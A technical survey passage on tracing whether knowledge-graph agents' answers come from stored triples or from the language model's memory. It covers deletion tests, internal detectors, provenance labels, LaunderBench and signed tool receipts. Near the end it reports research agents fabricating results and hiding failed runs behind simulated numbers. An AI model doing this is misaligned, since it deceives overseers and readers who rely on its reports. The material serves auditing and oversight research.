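*GenSPARQL* (2026) adds an operator, GENOP, to the query language, so query writers must state where the language model should supply a value instead of leaving generation hidden inside an agent's loop. For example, a graph of the 2026 football World Cup might list players but not their positions. The query finds the 26 Argentine players in the graph, then uses GENOP to ask the model "Position of Lionel Messi?" and the same question about each of the others. The model's reply for Messi, "Forward", becomes the value of the variable ?pos.

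A reader who has the query can therefore tell that every value of ?pos came from a model. But the paper describes no mark on individual values in the results, so "Forward" appears as ordinary text beside names from the graph. The demonstration software has a separate view that connects generated names with the entities they matched, but someone who receives only the table of results doesn't get that view.

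Matching can replace the model's wording with the graph's identifier. If the model writes "Emiliano Martinez" and the graph has an entry for Emiliano Martínez, the result contains only the identifier for that entry. The software has to know which values the model generated to match them by similarity, so it could pass that information on. At the default threshold of 0.85, matching found 83% of the entities that the models had named correctly and made one wrong match. At 0.8, it matched "Australia" to the entry for the USA.

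The missing mark matters because many of the values are wrong. Three open models gave the correct position for 55% to 59% of the players they answered for, while always answering "midfielder" would have been right for 33%. They did better on Nobel laureates' birth years, getting 69% to 90% right. The software doesn't write these values to the graph, so a wrong one can appear in a later search as a stored fact only if someone saves the results there.

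## Testing whether an answer depended on the graph

Neither Generate-on-Graph's record nor a table of GenSPARQL results marks which values the model wrote. Without a trustworthy record of where each value came from, an auditor can still test a single answer by changing the graph, running the agent again and seeing whether the answer changes. The auditor can also look for signs of memory use in the model's internal activity, though this usually requires access to its weights. Both methods estimate what the answer depended on, but an answer can depend on something that doesn't support it.

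### Deleting or changing a triple

Suppose a graph stores Cupertino's time zone directly and also implies it by placing Cupertino in California and California on Pacific time. An agent answers "Pacific" and cites the triple (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time). An auditor then edits the graph and reruns the agent. The table shows what four kinds of agent would answer.

| Change to the graph | Needs the cited triple | Uses either stored route | Uses the graph, then memory | Uses only memory |
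|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pacific | Pacific | Pacific | Pacific |
| Cited triple deleted | No answer | Pacific | Pacific | Pacific |
| Both time zones deleted | No answer | No answer | Pacific | Pacific |
| Both time zones changed to Eastern | Eastern | Eastern | Eastern | Pacific |

If the auditor deletes only the cited triple, an unchanged answer may mean that the agent used memory or that it found the route through California. Deleting both time-zone triples rules out the California route. It still doesn't show whether the agent used the graph in the original run, because a gap-filling agent such as Generate-on-Graph could generate the deleted triple itself and produce a record much like the original.

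Changing the stored value is a better test for these agents because it leaves no missing value for the agent to fill in. If the answer becomes "Eastern", the agent must have used the graph. If it stays "Pacific", the agent may have ignored the graph, or it may have read "Eastern" and rejected it as wrong.

Answers also vary between runs, so a single rerun is weak evidence. It's better to compare rates:

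effect = (share of original answers on the unedited graph) − (share on the edited graph)

If an agent answers "Pacific" in nine of ten runs before the deletion and eight of ten after it, the effect is 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.

Editing the graph cannot remove a triple that the model wrote, such as the one naming "Orangemen" as the Syracuse mascot. The auditor would have to edit the agent's record instead and restart the run from that point. This would be a more direct test than Kang and colleagues' check of whether stored triples could have led to the answer.

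### Citations that support an answer and citations that influenced it

A source can support an answer without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that states this. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have already known it and then looked for a document to support it. They call the second case post-rationalization. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. A citation counts as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

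Stored triples can also influence an answer without supporting it. The triples about Appalachian peaks probably helped Xu and colleagues' agent recall that the range is in North America, but none of them contained that fact.

Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model trained to cite documents, answer questions from Natural Questions. To test how easily its citations changed, they copied a short phrase from a cited statement into another document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when that document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random.

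Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman TV episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available. Citations moved like this for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the question set. The rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the model, the copied phrases and the scoring differed.

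They also show why such tests need an unedited baseline. They selected documents that the answer already cited for something else, so the citation rate without the added phrase was 100%. When they added the phrase to one of these documents, the model cited it 79% to 90% of the time. Without the baseline, that rate would look like severe post-rationalization.

Three search agents trained to give correct answers moved their citations about as often as the base model, so rewarding correct answers didn't make citations more faithful. A moved citation shows that the model matches words when it cites, but not that the answer came from memory, since the model may well have read about Ledger in the article it first cited.

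### Removing what an agent cited from the graph

In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) applied deletion tests to agents that search a knowledge graph. They chose 30 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop question set based on Wikipedia. Twelve had a clear chain to the answer, 12 had plausible wrong routes and six required comparisons. They built the graph from the paragraphs that accompany the questions. It had 1,815 entities and 1,692 relationships, with passages of text attached.

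Every system used Mistral-Small-4-119B. The main agent could search for entities, inspect their neighbours, read passages and submit an answer with citations. A "visited only" version rejected citations to entities the agent hadn't visited, and an "evidence first" version made the agent validate its evidence before answering. For comparison, a simpler system retrieved material from the graph once and answered from a single prompt.

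To reduce the influence of memory, the team dropped the five of 30 questions that the model answered correctly on its own, which left 25. On average, the agents visited between 10.5 and 11.9 entities per question but cited fewer than two. For each question, the team used the record of the original run to edit the graph, then started a new run. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Change to the graph | Main agent | Evidence first | Visited only | Single prompt |
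|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Cited entities removed | 36 | 32 | 40 | 28 |
| Same number removed at random | 84 | 76 | 80 | 59 |
| All but cited entities removed | 68 | 28 | 24 | 48 |
| Text of all uncited entities hidden | 72 | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68 | 68 | 60 | 56 |
| Text and details of visited but uncited entities hidden | 72 | 60 | 52 | 40 |

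Removing the cited entities roughly halved accuracy, while random removal had little effect, so the cited entities mattered to the answers. For the main agent, 13 correct answers became wrong and three wrong ones became right. An imbalance that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The random control is slightly unclear, because the paper describes it both as removing entities and as removing passages.

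The systems still answered 28% to 40% of the questions correctly without the cited entities. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the citations don't fully account for the answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents found another route or used memory. Dropping the five questions doesn't rule out memory, because a model may know both facts in a two-hop question but fail to combine them when asked directly. An agent working in steps could retrieve one fact and recall the other.

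The cited entities were often not enough by themselves. When the team removed everything else, the two stricter agents fell below 30%. Restoring the graph's structure, but not the text of uncited entities, brought them back to 60% and 64%. The team attributes this to neighbouring entities and relations, which guide the search even when the agent doesn't cite them. That is plausible, though the stricter agents may also have had trouble passing their own checks in a nearly empty graph.

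The evidence about entities that the agents visited but didn't cite is weaker. With these entities removed, the main agent lost two correct answers and each stricter agent lost three. Random removal changed 31% of the main agent's outputs even though 18 of its 19 correct answers stayed correct, so outputs evidently vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the citations. A rerun on the unedited graph would have helped measure this variation, but the paper doesn't report one.

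These agents also had no action for writing missing triples into the record, so the results show how well citations account for a search, but not how well they would reveal that a fact was generated.

### Signs of memory use inside the model

Some methods estimate a model's use of memory from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. Many build on Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, who worked with retrieved passages. They calculate two scores as the model writes an answer:

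- The context score E starts from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. It measures how similar the most heavily weighted words in the retrieved text are to the word the model is writing.
- The memory score P measures how much the feed-forward layers, which appear to hold much of a model's factual knowledge, change its prediction of the next word.

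ReDeEP then combines the scores:

hallucination score = Σ αP − Σ βE

The sums cover selected layers and attention heads, and α and β are fitted weights. A high score means memory contributed a lot and the retrieved text contributed little. Choosing the layers and heads takes tuning for each model and dataset.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, avoid this choice. They replace the retrieved documents with random ones and measure how much the model's predictions change. A large change suggests that the model was using the documents. To estimate how much the model relies on memory, they track how late in its layers the prediction settles. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds a measure of uncertainty about meaning to ReDeEP's scores.

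All three methods predict hallucinations. A knowledge-source probe instead predicts where an answer came from, using a small classifier trained on activations. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) trains one by giving the model statements that contradict what it learned, then checking which version it repeats. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this mixes where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. For their training examples, they first test whether the model can name an entity without help. If it can, they remove the name from the passage so that the model has to use memory; otherwise, they leave the name in so that the model has to read it. On tests with conflicting statements, their probe had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the older probe.

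*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to triples. One score measures how much attention the model gives to the shortest path between the question and the answer. Another measures how closely the model's activations match the retrieved triples.

| Method | Reported accuracy | What it requires | Use with other models |
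|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, by Sun and colleagues | AUROC 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, a hand-labelled set | Attention and activations | Needs new tuning |
| LUMINA, by Yeh and colleagues | AUROC 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth, 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG | Activations and a second pass with random documents | Can score another model's answers |
| Probe by Brink and colleagues | F1 0.91 to 0.96, and accuracy of about 0.92 or more on two other question sets | Activations | Needs a new probe for each model |
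| Graph detector by Li and colleagues | AUROC 0.83 and 0.85 on one-hop film questions | Attention, activations and the path to the correct answer | Results for two small models |

The graph detector's results are the least useful here, although the method sounds closest to what an auditor needs. Without surface cues such as the answer's length and number of commas, its AUROC fell to 0.66 and 0.67. It also needs the path to the correct answer, which an auditor usually doesn't have.

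The probe is more promising, but its score fell to 0.72 when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage. Classifiers given only the text, without any activations, scored 0.65 to 0.67 on the probe's training data, so wording may account for part of the probe's success.

Someone who uses a model through a commercial service can't normally see its activations. LUMINA partly avoids this problem by having an open model process the closed model's answer. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers trained on signals from Qwen3-0.6B also work on answers from GPT-4.1-mini. This approach can help find answers that don't fit the retrieved text. But the signals reflect how the small model processes the answer, so they can't directly show which source the larger model used.

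### Asking the model where its answer came from

It's much easier to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a question with a one-sentence document, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. For example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document names France's capital or Canada's. It then attributes the answer to the document in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second.

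The team tested what determines these reports by editing the model's cache, which holds the internal state left by text it has already processed. Replacing the document's part of the cache after the model had answered never changed the report. When the team instead replaced the part for the question and answer with its counterpart from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document, every report changed to match the other run. The report therefore depends on a trace left while the model was answering, not on a fresh reading of the document.

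This trace is also connected to the model's choice of answer. When the team shifted the internal state of two of the models in the corresponding direction as they answered, 51% to 85% of the answers switched between the document's version and the remembered one.

These results suggest that self-reports may be more than guesses made after the fact, but they don't show that the reports are accurate. The team kept only runs where the original answer and report were as expected. The results also leave open whether the trace reflects the model's use of the document or only the presence of the answer in it.

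### When the context contains the model's own triple

Methods that separate context from memory are weak on gap-filling agents because a generated triple is already part of the context by the time the agent answers. If the model copies "Orangemen" from its last observation, a detector may correctly classify the answer as coming from the context. An auditor could conclude that the answer was grounded, even though the model had written the triple from memory one round earlier.

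This is an inference, because none of the detector papers described here tests triples that an agent wrote itself. One result supports it. When a model could have answered from either memory or the passage, Brink and colleagues' probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. A recalled triple creates much the same situation, because the fact is in both the model's memory and the record.

An experiment with inserted triples shows that answers can depend on such facts. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a model to add triples to a small retrieved graph from which they had removed every triple containing the answer. A separate, unchanged model M then answered from the expanded graph. For question q, retrieved triples c and inserted triples I, they count an insertion as successful if

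M(q, c) is wrong and M(q, c ∪ I) is right

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 27.6% of answers were correct when the inserted triples came from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and 33.1% were correct when they came from the trained version. Only the inserted triples differed between the two cases, so they must account for the higher accuracy.

GPT-4o judged that 80% to 96% of the inserted triples couldn't be derived from the retrieved ones, and Ying and colleagues attribute those triples to the model's memory. But the same label would apply to triples the model made up, because it depends only on whether the retrieved triples imply the new one. If an inserted triple had corrected an answer, deleting it would make the answer wrong again. This would show that the answer depended on the triple, but it wouldn't provide any support for the triple from outside the model.

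An auditor could reduce this problem by applying the detector when the agent writes each triple, as well as when it answers. In the Guatemala run, this might show that the agent inferred the country from the stored type "Guatemalan department" but recalled the fact that Guatemala is in Central America. The auditor would have to check every generated triple that fed into a later one, and the errors would add up. If a detector is right 92% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get three such steps all right only 78% of the time (0.92³).

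## Recording where each triple came from and carrying it to the answer

Deletion tests and detectors estimate where an answer came from after the agent has given it. The program that runs the agent could instead record each triple's origin as it goes. Most answers need several triples, so the program also has to combine their origins into one label for the answer. That label then has to stay attached to the answer when the model turns the record into prose.

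### What to record for each triple

Anyone checking a triple needs to know which action produced it, what source the action drew on, what inputs the action took, and whether the triple was retrieved, predicted or generated. The table shows these four fields for one triple of each kind.

| Field | (Guatemala, continent, North America) | (Prince William, spouse, Catherine) | (Guatemala, geographic_region, Central America) |
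|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Search[Guatemala], with its query | Link prediction for the missing spouse | Generate[Central America includes Guatemala] |
| Source | Freebase, with the date of the copy | ComplEx, with the graph it learned from | The language model, with its version and the date |
| Inputs | The entity and the chosen relation | The list of candidates, with Catherine's rank and score | The thought and triples in the prompt, and every draft |
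| Origin | Retrieved | Predicted | Generated |

The source field needs a date or version as well as a name. The stored triple about the Phillies' stadium was correct until the stadium changed its name, and "GPT-4" has referred to several models. Xu and colleagues give the exact OpenAI model versions they used (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613), so someone with access to the same version could measure how often it gets a given kind of fact wrong.

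Recording the inputs matters most when a triple turns out to be false. If a reader discovers that "Orangemen" isn't the Syracuse mascot, the program can look up all later triples whose prompts contained the bad one and re-examine them. The saved drafts also show that one in three placed Cupertino in the Eastern time zone. TGComplete already stores source passages with the triples it accepts, which fills the source field for facts from text.

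The program can't record whether the model recalled a generated triple or inferred it from the triples in the prompt, so the label "generated" has to cover both uncheckable guesses and inferences that a reader could check.

### Storing the record with the graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV-DM, a general model for such records, in 2013. It describes entities, such as documents or triples; activities, such as a search; and agents, the people or software responsible. Standard links connect them. In the Guatemala run, the Generate action is an activity that *used* the triples in its prompt, and the triple placing Guatemala in Central America *was generated by* that activity. A third link, *was derived from*, connects one entity to another whose content it reworks.

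In PROV, "generated" means only that some activity produced the entity. A program could therefore truthfully record that a search "generated" a list of stored triples, and a reader could mistake them for triples the model wrote. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, avoids this problem for retrieved documents by marking any document that existed before the run as external and recording no activity that produced it. The same treatment would suit stored triples, although a separate origin field would still be clearest to a reader who doesn't know PROV.

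The program then has to attach these descriptions to individual triples. RDF, the W3C's standard format for graph data, offers two convenient ways.

A named graph adds a fourth item to each triple, giving (h, r, t, g), where g names the group the triple belongs to. The program can put all the triples from one Generate action into one group and describe the group once. This would also help with saved guesses. If the agent saves the mascot triple in a group for generated facts, a later query that searches only the Freebase group won't return it. The query has to specify the group because Virtuoso, the database Xu and colleagues used to serve Freebase, searches all the groups together by default.

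RDF-star instead allows a whole triple to be the head of another:

((Guatemala, geographic_region, Central America), origin, generated)

RDF-star can describe a triple without adding it to the graph as a fact, so the program can keep a rejected draft, such as the one with Eastern time, only as history. But RDF-star treats every occurrence of a triple as the same triple. If Freebase stores a fact and the model also writes it, both origins attach to the one triple, and the program can no longer tell which inputs belong to which origin. Giving each occurrence its own identifier fixes this.

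### Combining the labels

Rank the labels so that retrieved is above predicted and predicted is above generated. A path is only as strong as its weakest triple, and an answer takes the best label among its paths:

label(path) = the lowest label among its triples

label(answer) = the highest label among its paths

"Path" here means every triple needed to answer the question, so if a question has two conditions, the path has to cover both. An answer with no path, such as one that Think-on-Graph gives from memory after its search fails, gets a fourth and lowest label, "no recorded path".

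The ranking orders facts by how far a reader can trace them, not by how likely they are to be true. A strong model's memory of a famous capital is probably more reliable than a link predictor's top prediction, but a reader can inspect the stored triples behind the prediction.

This rule is a simple case of a result from database theory. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) showed how to carry labels through a query using two operations. Multiplication combines the labels of facts that an answer needs together, and addition combines the labels of alternative ways to reach it. The labels and operations must form a semiring, which roughly means they obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, except that subtraction and division may be impossible. This rule meets the requirement by using the lowest label for multiplication and the highest for addition.

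Their more general idea is to give each fact its own letter and postpone the choice of labels. Suppose the record has two routes to the time zone of Apple's headquarters:

| Letter | Step | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| a | Apple's headquarters is in Cupertino | Retrieved |
| b | Cupertino is on Pacific time | Generated |
| c | Cupertino is in California | Retrieved |
| d | California is on Pacific time | Retrieved |
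| s | Places in California share the state's time zone | A rule that people have checked |

The answer's formula is ab + acds. The first route is labeled "generated" because of b. If the rule s doesn't lower the second route's label, that route is labeled "retrieved", and so is the answer. The rule needs its own letter because it doesn't always hold. El Paso is in Texas but keeps Mountain time, while most of the state is on Central time.

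The same formula can be used to answer other questions without running the agent again. If the graph lost triple d, setting d to zero would leave only ab, and the label would drop to "generated". The rule treats a path with one generated triple the same as a path with five, but using probabilities instead of labels distinguishes them. If each generated triple has an independent 90% chance of being true, a path with one gets a probability of 90%, and a path with five gets 0.9⁵, or 59%.

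### Guatemala again

The agent had to name a country that contains the Alta Verapaz Department and lies in Central America. The agent's record contains two ways to meet each condition.

| Condition | Letter | Support in the record | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains Alta Verapaz | x₁ | The department's stored type, "Guatemalan department" | Retrieved |
| | s | The inference from that type to the country | Made by the model, but easy to check |
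| | x₂ | (Alta Verapaz Department, administrative_area_of, Guatemala) | Generated |
| Lies in Central America | x₃ | (Central America, includes, Guatemala) | Generated |
| | x₄ | (Guatemala, geographic_region, Central America) | Generated |

The formula is

(x₁s + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) = x₁sx₃ + x₁sx₄ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₄

All four paths contain x₃ or x₄, so all four get the label "generated", and so does the answer. Accepting the inference s makes no difference, because the weak point is the second condition. The triples about North America don't help either, since they would fit a country outside Central America just as well.

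"Guatemala" is correct, and its label doesn't mean that it is wrong. The label identifies the one claim that needs checking, which the reader can do in a few seconds with an atlas. The same answer would be labelled "retrieved" if the experimenters had left the deleted triples in the graph and the agent had found them, or "predicted" if a link predictor had supplied the region and the reader accepted s.

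The rule also gives no credit for repeating a fact, as x₃ and x₄ do. Because it takes the highest label, four generated paths give the same result as one, whereas counting paths would give four.

### Influence, derivation and support

Labeling a path assumes that the path supports the answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish several relationships that are easy to confuse when reading an agent's record, four of which matter most for gap filling.

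| Relationship | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The program gave the item to a step | A stored triple in the prompt of a Generate action |
| Dependence | The step would have gone differently without the item | A search that changes when someone deletes the triple |
| Derivation | The content is a reworking of the item's content | A summary of a passage |
| Support | Anyone who accepts the item has good reason to accept the claim | A passage that states the triple |

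Use and dependence concern what influenced a conclusion. Wang and colleagues note that a tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and that a false memory can lead to an action without supporting anything. They treat recall as a special case. If a model states something from memory while a document is in its prompt, the document was in use but the statement doesn't derive from it. This fits the triple about Central America, which the model probably wrote from memory while triples about Guatemala were in its prompt.

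An origin label is most likely to miss cases where a claim is derived from a source that doesn't support it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a claim that misreports a real passage. The wrong World Series date is similar, because the agent copied it from an unrelated stored triple. A program that looked only for a retrieved triple containing the answer would label the date "retrieved". To avoid this, the program also has to check that the path meets the conditions in the question.

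A source supports a claim if the claim follows when the source is taken as given. The generated mascot triple therefore supports the answer "Orangemen", but an answer is grounded only if its chain of support eventually reaches something outside the model. A reader needs the support links to follow that chain and the origin of each triple to see where it ends.

The program can log use directly, but establishing dependence requires rerunning the agent with something changed, and establishing support requires a person or another model to compare contents. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone building an agent for audit should spend money on reruns and careful judgments of support, because more detailed logging provides neither.

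The program also has to decide which triples count towards an answer, since it can record what was in the model's prompt but not which parts the model used. Counting every triple in the record is cautious, but one irrelevant guess would then change the label of a fully retrieved answer to "generated". Counting only the triples on the best path is less strict, and it can label an answer "retrieved" when it actually came from the model's training. Showing both labels would be easy, and a reader could look more closely when they differ, though they agree in the Guatemala example.

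In a survey with 25 benchmark entries, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and any later repairs. Citation benchmarks check whether a source supports a claim but don't include the agent's tools or memory. Tool-safety benchmarks include the tools but mostly lack judgments about claims. The survey found its material by following citations from 15 starting works, and no independent second reader checked the ratings, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark.

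### Whether a model uses the record it receives

The model that writes the answer may ignore the record of where each triple came from, even if that record is complete and correct. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured this for records of who cites whom. Each of its 100 main scenarios contains a question about an invented subject, so that models can't answer from memory, and five web pages that appear to agree on the answer. In one scenario, every page says that the town of Veramoor dates from 1204, but the citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing.

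The scenarios cover 20 subject areas. In some, each page cites the next; in others, all the pages cite the forum post directly; and in others, they form two chains that look independent but share the same origin. Of the 100 scenarios, 96 have a matching control in which at least two independent primary records support the claim. A third version keeps the weak origin but adds an editor's note that the figure is unverified. Claude Opus drafted the scenarios, and a series of checks, partly done by GPT-5.5, rejected about 40% of first drafts.

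A judge model then classified each answer by whether it presented the claim as established. Presenting a claim with a weak origin as established counts as laundering. Two stronger judges agreed with about 98% of these classifications. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of claims that each model presented as established.

| Model | Weak origin | Weak origin with editor's note | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
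|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 4 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 1 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 0 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 1 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
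| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

Laundering rates ranged from 0% to 96%. The five models at 5% or below still accepted between 79% and 100% of the controls, so caution alone doesn't explain their low rates. Among the six models that laundered most, 79% of the answers that laundered cited agreement between several sources. Two of the best performers, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, also helped build the test, but every commercial model stayed in the same high- or low-laundering group when models from other companies wrote the scenarios.

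The last two columns come from a stricter experiment. Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style, which removed any admission of guessing from the forum posts, and changed only two citations between the versions. A model could then tell one shared origin from two separate ones only by following the citations. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still responded strongly to the difference. Haiku and Sonnet did not, so their low scores in the main test evidently depended on the forum post's admission. This matters for origin records because a generated triple contains no admission that the model guessed.

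### Giving the model a conclusion instead of a graph

Jiao and colleagues next gave models increasing amounts of help on 30 of the weak-origin scenarios. GPT-4o-mini still laundered 22 of the 30 when it received the full citation graph. It laundered 6 when it received a list of the original sources, and 4 when it first wrote its own structured diagnosis. It laundered none when the prompt gave it the verdict, either as the type of source or as how firmly it could state the claim.

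A gap-filling agent that passes its model a full PROV graph may therefore achieve little, especially with a weaker model. Telling the model "This answer depends on a fact that the model wrote" is probably more useful than giving it the links from which it could work that out. A more explicit structure can even do harm. In a separate test, models had to say who had heard a report first-hand and who had heard it through someone else. GPT-4o called no relayed reports first-hand when the chain appeared as ordinary sentences, but it made that mistake on 29 of 60 when it received the same chain as an explicit list of links. GPT-4.1 did much better with the list, making one such mistake instead of 15.

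The prompt's instructions also matter. Jiao and colleagues' standard prompt asked models to state how well established the answer was and reminded them to be accurate about the evidence. When both instructions were removed, GPT-4o-mini missed the editor's note in 28 of 100 scenarios instead of 4. Generate-on-Graph's prompt doesn't ask the model to state how well established the answer is. It asks for an answer that appeared in the triples, so adding labels to the triples without changing the prompt might have a limited effect.

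### Labels that disappear in a summary

In many agents, one step reads the sources and another writes the answer from a summary. Jiao and colleagues tested this arrangement by withholding the pages from the second step. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly judged 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases to be weak or circular. But when it answered from its own summary, it stated 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching the model's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3.

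The judgment was present in almost every case, but the summary left it out. An origin label could be lost in the same way if a model condenses a long record or if memory software rewrites it, as the two products in Kwon's experiments rewrote a hedged remark.

With a correct label from Claude Opus, four cheaper models stated none of 400 weak-origin claims as established and accepted all 384 controls. A fixed English sentence worked as well as structured data. Asking Opus to write the warning into its summary in its own words also prevented all the laundering, but the four models then accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because the summaries sometimes added other reservations. A program should therefore copy the label word for word instead of letting the model paraphrase it.

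The program can also add the label to the final answer, so the model only has to return the name. If the model returns "Guatemala", the program can print "Guatemala (depends on a fact written by the model)".

### How far these results apply to generated triples

LaunderBench tests whether a model mistakes repetitions of one weak source for independent support. It doesn't test triples that the model wrote itself, so applying its results to gap filling is an inference.

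The Guatemala record repeats one unsupported fact in two directions, much as several pages repeat one forum post. But LaunderBench's subjects are fictional, so the model has no prior opinion about them, whereas a model that has just written "Orangemen" presumably already associates the name with Syracuse. A label saying "generated" would have to compete with that association. However, a smaller effect would be enough here, because the label needs to change only how firmly the model states the answer, which may be correct.

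The experiment would be easy to adapt. One could label the generated triples in some of Xu and colleagues' runs but not others, then compare how often the final answer presents a generated fact as something the agent found. None of the work described here has done this. The result would probably depend on the model, since the models that launder most in LaunderBench are mostly older or cheaper ones. Cheap models still matter because developers often use them for the smaller steps inside an agent.

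### Wrong labels and labels that models write

Models that follow labels may follow them even when they are wrong. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the labels, and it wrongly described 41 of the 100 weak-origin cases as resting on independent sources. The four models that received these labels stated the claim as established in 159 of the 164 responses where the label was wrong, and in none of the 236 where it was right. A wrong label can therefore be worse than no label if the model would have judged correctly without it.

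Self-labelling is a poor basis for a record for the same reason. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 23 of the 100 weak cases when it had to write the label, so attaching its own label reduced its laundering only from 96 to 73. Small open models labelled too many cases as weak. Mistral-7B marked all 100 weak cases as weak, but also 95 of the 96 controls, which would make the label useless to a reader.

Wang and colleagues rank records by how they were produced and consider an agent's statement about itself the weakest kind. Recording a triple's basic origin doesn't require such a statement, because the program can label the triple according to the action it ran, before the model sees the result. This follows the rule in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that model output keeps its weak status whatever channel carries it.

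The program's labels can still be wrong about where a fact originally came from. If an agent saved a guess without a label, the program would label it "retrieved" when the agent later looked it up. A triple that JCQL's small model learned from the large one would be labelled "predicted". Catching these cases requires keeping a triple's origin with it when it enters a store or training set, which is much more work than labelling one run.

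The cost of labels depends on what produces them. In LaunderBench, a model has to judge the sources. Using Opus for this cost $11.30 per 1,000 scenarios, plus 9 cents per 1,000 each time a cheaper model used the labels. That was slightly less than the $12.80 for having Opus answer the questions directly, and much less if several steps reused the same label. GPT-5-mini wrote labels that worked equally well on the weak-origin cases for $1.40 per 1,000. A program that labels triples as generated avoids this expense because it has nothing to judge. It mainly requires storage and changes to every component that handles triples.

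### Execution records and receipts

A label showing where a triple came from is only as reliable as the log behind it, and some systems from 2026 are designed to make such logs harder to lose or fake. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that plans experiments, runs them and writes a scientific paper. Such agents can report made-up results as real, much as an agent can treat a triple it generated as retrieved evidence. An earlier study of such agents found fabricated or unverified results in roughly 80% of cases, and in some of these the agent had covered up a failed run with simulated numbers.

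YouRA keeps its hypotheses, test outcomes and pointers to evidence in files outside the conversation, and records when each change was made and who or what was responsible. After each run, a separate check looks for made-up data and for results written into the code instead of calculated by it. If it finds any, the agent has to fix the experiment before passing the evidence on. A later review compares the finished paper with the files.

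On ten research tasks, model judges gave YouRA's papers higher overall scores than papers from two other systems, with each of three underlying models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, YouRA's papers scored 5.05 out of 10, compared with 4.42 and 3.88 for the others. Removing the files or the separate controller that reads them lowered the score. These scores measure paper quality, so they are only indirect evidence that the records prevent unsupported claims. YouRA's records are ordinary files, so whoever runs the agent could edit them.

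A receipt offers stronger protection. After running a tool, the program computes a code from a secret key and the details of the call:

receipt = code(key, action, inputs, output, time)

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the source of the example about Alice's three emails, proposes receipts for tool results. Making a valid receipt requires a key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce one for a search that didn't happen. This kind of check would have caught the invented search result in MiroFish, because the program would have had no receipt for the post by "VibeCodeKing".

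A receipt wouldn't have caught "Orangemen". The agent really did run a Generate action that returned that name, so the receipt would be valid. It would help only if it included the type of action and the reader could see that type. Wang and colleagues make the same point about protected logs in general. Such logs can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but a judgment in the record may still be wrong.

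Wang and colleagues found no report of logs being signed or protected against later changes in any of the agent systems they compared. Unprotected logs are acceptable when developers are debugging their own agent, but less so when an outside auditor relies on a log that the operator could have edited. Protection also conflicts with privacy, because a full record may contain confidential documents, passwords or personal details. One option they raise is to sign only the record's structure, meaning its items, links and order. An auditor could then confirm that a Generate action came between the last search and the answer, and that nobody had deleted it, without reading the record's contents.
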